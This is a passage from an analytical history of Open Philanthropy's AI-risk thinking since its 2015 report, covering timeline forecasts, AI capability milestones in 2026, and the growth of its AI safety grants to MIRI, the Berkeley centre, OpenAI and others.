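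Other sceptics pointed out that AI researchers had raised false alarms before. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. After about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the early forecasts. But he thought one period of excessive hype was reason to discount current forecasts only moderately, especially as researchers had been fairly careful since.

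### AI in December 2026

Mathematics is where AI has come closest to meeting the first of Karnofsky's criteria. The Riemann hypothesis, which the machine in Bostrom's example consumes the solar system trying to resolve, has now been proved. Understanding AI (November 2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found the proof with the company's model Claude. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

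But the criterion requires AI to do everything a scientist does, and AI is much less reliable at ordinary research work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. And no technology developed by AI has yet caused a transition like the industrial revolution.

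The second criterion, on jobs and wages, is further from being met. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch expects more of its employees than a "typical human" could do, so these results alone do not rule out HLMI. But the tasks were all desk work, while many of the world's jobs are physical. The third criterion is not met either, since neither AI surveillance nor autonomous weapons have transformed civilisation on the scale Karnofsky had in mind.

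### What the missed dates show

HLMI did not arrive by 2024, the year by which the median most-cited author had given it a 10% chance. This is very weak evidence about whether 10% was a good estimate. Suppose one forecaster had given HLMI a 1% chance of arriving by then and another had given it 10%. The first gave a probability of 0.99 to what happened and the second gave 0.90, so the outcome favours the first by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be about 52% confident in the first. HLMI's arrival would have favoured the second by ten to one, but it would take about two dozen independent forecasts like this, all of events that did not happen, to favour the first by that much.

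The 2015 report's own statements are even harder to test, because "some time this century" cannot be proved wrong before 2100 and "at least a couple of decades" gives no exact date. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complained that people often state long-range forecasts too imprecisely to be judged for accuracy.

Karnofsky's forecast covered the 20 years from 2016, and a little more than half of them have passed. If he had spread a chance of exactly 10% evenly over that period, and people had since learned only that transformative AI did not arrive in the first ten years, the chance for the remaining ten would be 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. Most of what people have learned since 2016 suggests a higher chance. A few general methods have turned out to achieve a great deal, and Karnofsky's argument depended most on that possibility.

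Open Philanthropy's later estimates moved in the same direction. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15% and the median date at about 2050. In 2022 she recalled those estimates in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, where she raised the probability by 2036 to about 35% and brought the median forward to about 2040. Karnofsky was more cautious in 2021, writing on his blog, Cold Takes, that the probability was more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

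Even Cotra's dates may have been too late. She had estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when developers would be able to afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, her main error was underestimating how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected the effective computation available for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

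Forecasters still disagree widely. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The Institute polled them in April and May, before most of the year's AI advances in mathematics. Its milestone is stricter than HLMI in some ways, because it covers every such occupation and compares AI with the best workers.

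In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in Patel's published debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. On Patel's forecast, AI of the kind that worried Open Philanthropy would arrive within 15 years of the 2015 report, sooner than the couple of decades Open Philanthropy thought likely. Erdil's median date is 25 years after the report.

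## How did the report's judgments turn into large-scale funding?

Open Philanthropy promised money for AI safety before it published the report. Around May 2015, its staff told FLI to expect at least $1 million for its grant competition. The much larger sums that followed depended on arguments Open Philanthropy worked out later, especially about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

### The grant to the Future of Life Institute

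FLI had set aside about $6 million of Elon Musk's gift for the competition. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. The staff made their promise then, partly so FLI could plan the second round. In late June they attended the review panel's meeting and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

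FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made it awkward to fund short projects. If FLI gave $300,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects and the other $1.7 million to three-year projects, it would spend only $1.7 million in each of the next two years and leave $600,000 unused. Open Philanthropy's grant helped FLI fund short projects without leaving money unspent, and the staff also got many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

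FLI funded 37 projects, including two led by researchers whom Berger had interviewed in 2014. Russell's project was about learning human values, and Dietterich's was about systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Other winners studied AI's economic effects, human control of autonomous weapons, and how AI could explain its decisions. Open Philanthropy's staff had low confidence in their own favourites, which closely resembled the directions that Amodei and Steinhardt proposed in the report.

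The staff's main reservation was that the research might prove useless, a risk they considered inherent to the field. They also thought it fairly likely that other funders would have supported some of the projects. FLI had been hard to work with at times because it was both a partner and a fundraiser. Based on FLI's poll of reviewers, Open Philanthropy had expected significantly more very strong first-round proposals than its staff found. FLI had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that such small sums had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and that this partly explained why the winners included little work on deep learning.

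The page ends with a long list of personal ties. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst involved in the decision. One applicant was a paid advisor to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former director, Muehlhauser, now worked at GiveWell, and its current director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The expert panel provided some protection against favouritism, since it judged the proposals and Open Philanthropy mainly decided how far down the panel's ranking to fund.

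### From a promising cause to a major priority

In September 2015, GiveWell reported that the staff had raised AI's priority since making the grant. They had spent so much time on FLI that their search for a biosecurity specialist had suffered, and they thought they could have reached the same decision with less work. In March they had considered the AI field too thin to need a full-time specialist. By September it was growing quickly, and they had hired Dewey, who had been one of their main contacts at FLI, as a contractor to survey it.

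The staff also updated their spreadsheet of priorities. It is undated, but it links to a post of 13 August 2015 and lists a trial hire for AI, so it fits the September update. It shows how differently they saw the two leading causes:

| | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | High | High |
| Opportunities for a philanthropist | Relatively strong | Highly uncertain |
| Need for a full-time specialist | Very high | Medium |

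Around the time of the report, Open Philanthropy was much more confident that AI mattered than that it knew what to fund. It could list known preparations for biosecurity, such as watching for outbreaks and stockpiling medical supplies, but only research and education for AI. It wrote that credible opportunities in AI existed but were "difficult to evaluate".

By spring 2016, Open Philanthropy had decided to make AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, announced that Dewey would work on AI full-time and that he and Beckstead would give it significant time. He expected other work to suffer, including the search for new causes. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but set no such target for AI, where the aim was to prepare for later grants.

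### The case for priority in May 2016

Karnofsky explained this choice in a May 2016 post for Open Philanthropy. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that current technical work would be irrelevant. That argument was much weaker if there was a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He had also learned of more technical problems that researchers could already study. Even if their answers proved useless, paying people to work on them would build a community that might be needed later.

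The 20-year estimate determined how urgent Karnofsky thought the cause was. He wrote that if the probability had been negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. He considered 20 years a short time for a philanthropist trying to build a field.

He argued that the stakes more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". Suppose that AI safety has a 10% chance of mattering in that period, that prison reform is certain to matter, and that money is equally useful in both. AI safety is then the better choice if its stakes are more than ten times those of prison reform.

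But Karnofsky's 10% was the probability that transformative AI would arrive, not that it would go badly. If its arrival brought a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, the combined probability would be 0.5%, and the stakes would have to be more than 200 times as large. Karnofsky did not do this calculation, although his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, given the precautions people would take. A disaster that threatened civilisation could still meet the 200-fold threshold. The assumption that money would be equally useful is harder to defend, as the staff's own spreadsheet suggests.

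Open Philanthropy also asked 35 AI researchers outside its existing circle for a conversation, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. Its staff had spoken to 25 by the time of the post, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. This made Karnofsky slightly more positive about the cause.

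The staff's conversations with researchers justified no more than a slight change in their view. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people who the staff suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. Researchers also have some reason to be polite to a foundation that might soon offer grants in their field.

### MIRI and the Berkeley centre

Three recipients received most of the attention in the next few years:

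| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 over one year | $500,000 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 over three years | $10 million |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.3 million |

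Open Philanthropy carried out an unusually thorough review before making its grant to MIRI, which Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates to August 2016. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results, all from its "agent foundations" programme, which does highly theoretical work on questions such as how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it lacks the computing power to check.

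Open Philanthropy asked four of its advisors and eight outside academics to assess the work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the programme. According to the staff's summary, the advisors thought the results were comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisors strongly agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which was close to the scenario that had made AI urgent for Karnofsky.

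MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were only weak evidence against its work, but they gave Open Philanthropy no reason to fund it. The staff still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because few people were qualified to judge the research and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right values, and to compensate its staff for their time in the review.

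MIRI (2016) called this grant its largest to date. Fourteen months later, Open Philanthropy approved $1.25 million a year, close to the sum it had first rejected. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a third grant. The three grants totaled about $6.9 million.

Funding Russell's new centre at Berkeley was an easier decision. Open Philanthropy thought he was more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior academic it knew of. The staff also believed that philanthropists' successful attempts to build a field often included new academic centres. A centre would make it easier for students to learn about AI safety and for researchers to make a career of it. Russell did not plan to announce one without substantial new money.

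The staff recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their relevant advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation. This forecast is more precise than anything in the 2015 report, though Open Philanthropy had chosen the advisors who would judge the centre's reputation. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years.

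### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The grant to OpenAI was about four times as large as the FLI grant and the two grants of August 2016 combined. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. It had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week.

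Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might well have far more influence over the outcome than any group working only on risks. Open Philanthropy also found it hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred building a close relationship with an important developer over betting on one line of research. Its staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

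One objection to the grant is that it helped OpenAI build the technology that Open Philanthropy was worried about. General support can pay for any of an organisation's work, and a safety-minded funder's approval may help it recruit. OpenAI had other large sources of funding, which weakens the complaint that the grant sped up its research but also makes it less clear what Open Philanthropy got for its money.

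Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, treated the grant as payment for Karnofsky's seat on the board. A commenter on the post considered whether the money was instead for a good safety programme that OpenAI's internal politics had made hard to fund. The commenter would have welcomed that, but noted that it contradicted the grant page, which described the partnership as the main benefit.

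Whether the partnership was worth the money depends on what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy planned to review informally every year, and in more depth after three years, whether its involvement had made a concrete difference. It does not appear to have published these reviews, so outsiders have little basis for judging its largest early grant in AI safety by that standard.

### Advice from a small circle

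Open Philanthropy also disclosed on its OpenAI page that Amodei and Christiano, two of its advisors who worked at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had by then helped with the 2015 report, the FLI applications, the 20-year estimate and the review of MIRI. In May 2016, Karnofsky had acknowledged that he might be in an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced his views. Many of the people worried about AI belonged to that community, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

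The review of MIRI is good evidence against simple favouritism, because Open Philanthropy's staff published a harsh assessment of MIRI's work even though it had many friends there. But the outside academics helped to judge only how much progress MIRI had made. The advisors and staff judged whether MIRI's questions mattered for AI risk, and an echo chamber would distort that kind of judgment most.

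Open Philanthropy later responded by paying people who disagreed with it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen mention an essay contest in which the Forecasting Research Institute won the top prize for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking. They also describe two groups it had funded whose papers pointed toward opposite conclusions about whether language models make biological attacks easier. This shows that grantees could publicly disagree with their funder, though Open Philanthropy still decided which dissenting work to fund.

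### From millions to more than a billion dollars

In the early years Open Philanthropy mostly supported academic research, new institutions and training, because it was unsure which policies or technical methods would help. Some of these grants were small. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalled giving $250,000 in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year, each of about 100 people. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It admits only 4–7% of applicants, so some alumni would probably have entered the field without it.

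The totals rose steeply after 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers technical safety, security and efforts to build the field:

| Year | AI safety and security | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

Open Philanthropy's funding for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Berger's letter. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety and security, slightly more than in all of 2025. It expects its 2026 total for this work to be about as much as it gave to all causes in 2025. Biosecurity, its first choice among catastrophic risks in 2015, now receives far less than AI.

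Even the leadership did not foresee the latest jump in AI funding. Berger, who had ranked AI third in 2014, wrote in March 2026 that he had at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, and warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. The later post on urgent scaling attributes the change partly to rapid progress in AI, which made the staff think transformative AI might be only a few years away. They also expected new donors and wanted organisations to be ready to use the money.

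Grants became larger and decisions faster. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Open Philanthropy took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2016 it had scrutinised a $500,000 grant to MIRI far more closely. Faster decisions make sense if time is short, but they leave less room for the outside criticism that Karnofsky had wanted as a check on his own circle.

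### One funder in a small field

In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. It estimated that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which Open Philanthropy's $168 million would be about 22–37%. Its real share may be higher, because the $168 million does not appear to include all its policy work.

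When one funder is this large, its mistakes affect the whole field. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund was already active there. Its doubts about research can also be hard to overcome. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed most agent foundations work among the work Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund, and noted that Open Philanthropy might be wrong about some of it.

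A policy grant also affects how others see the recipient. According to 80,000 Hours, probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for wanting conservative groups to have conservative donors and European groups to have European ones. Its own views on policy also became firmer. In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful at that stage, but in 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments should already be using many of the policy tools they had.

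Open Philanthropy has responded to the concentration of funding by recruiting other donors. It told them it could usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, though this was its own estimate, made in an appeal for money. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. These donors help think tanks that need money from someone other than Good Ventures, but they do less to correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots, because many of them choose grants with help from the same staff.
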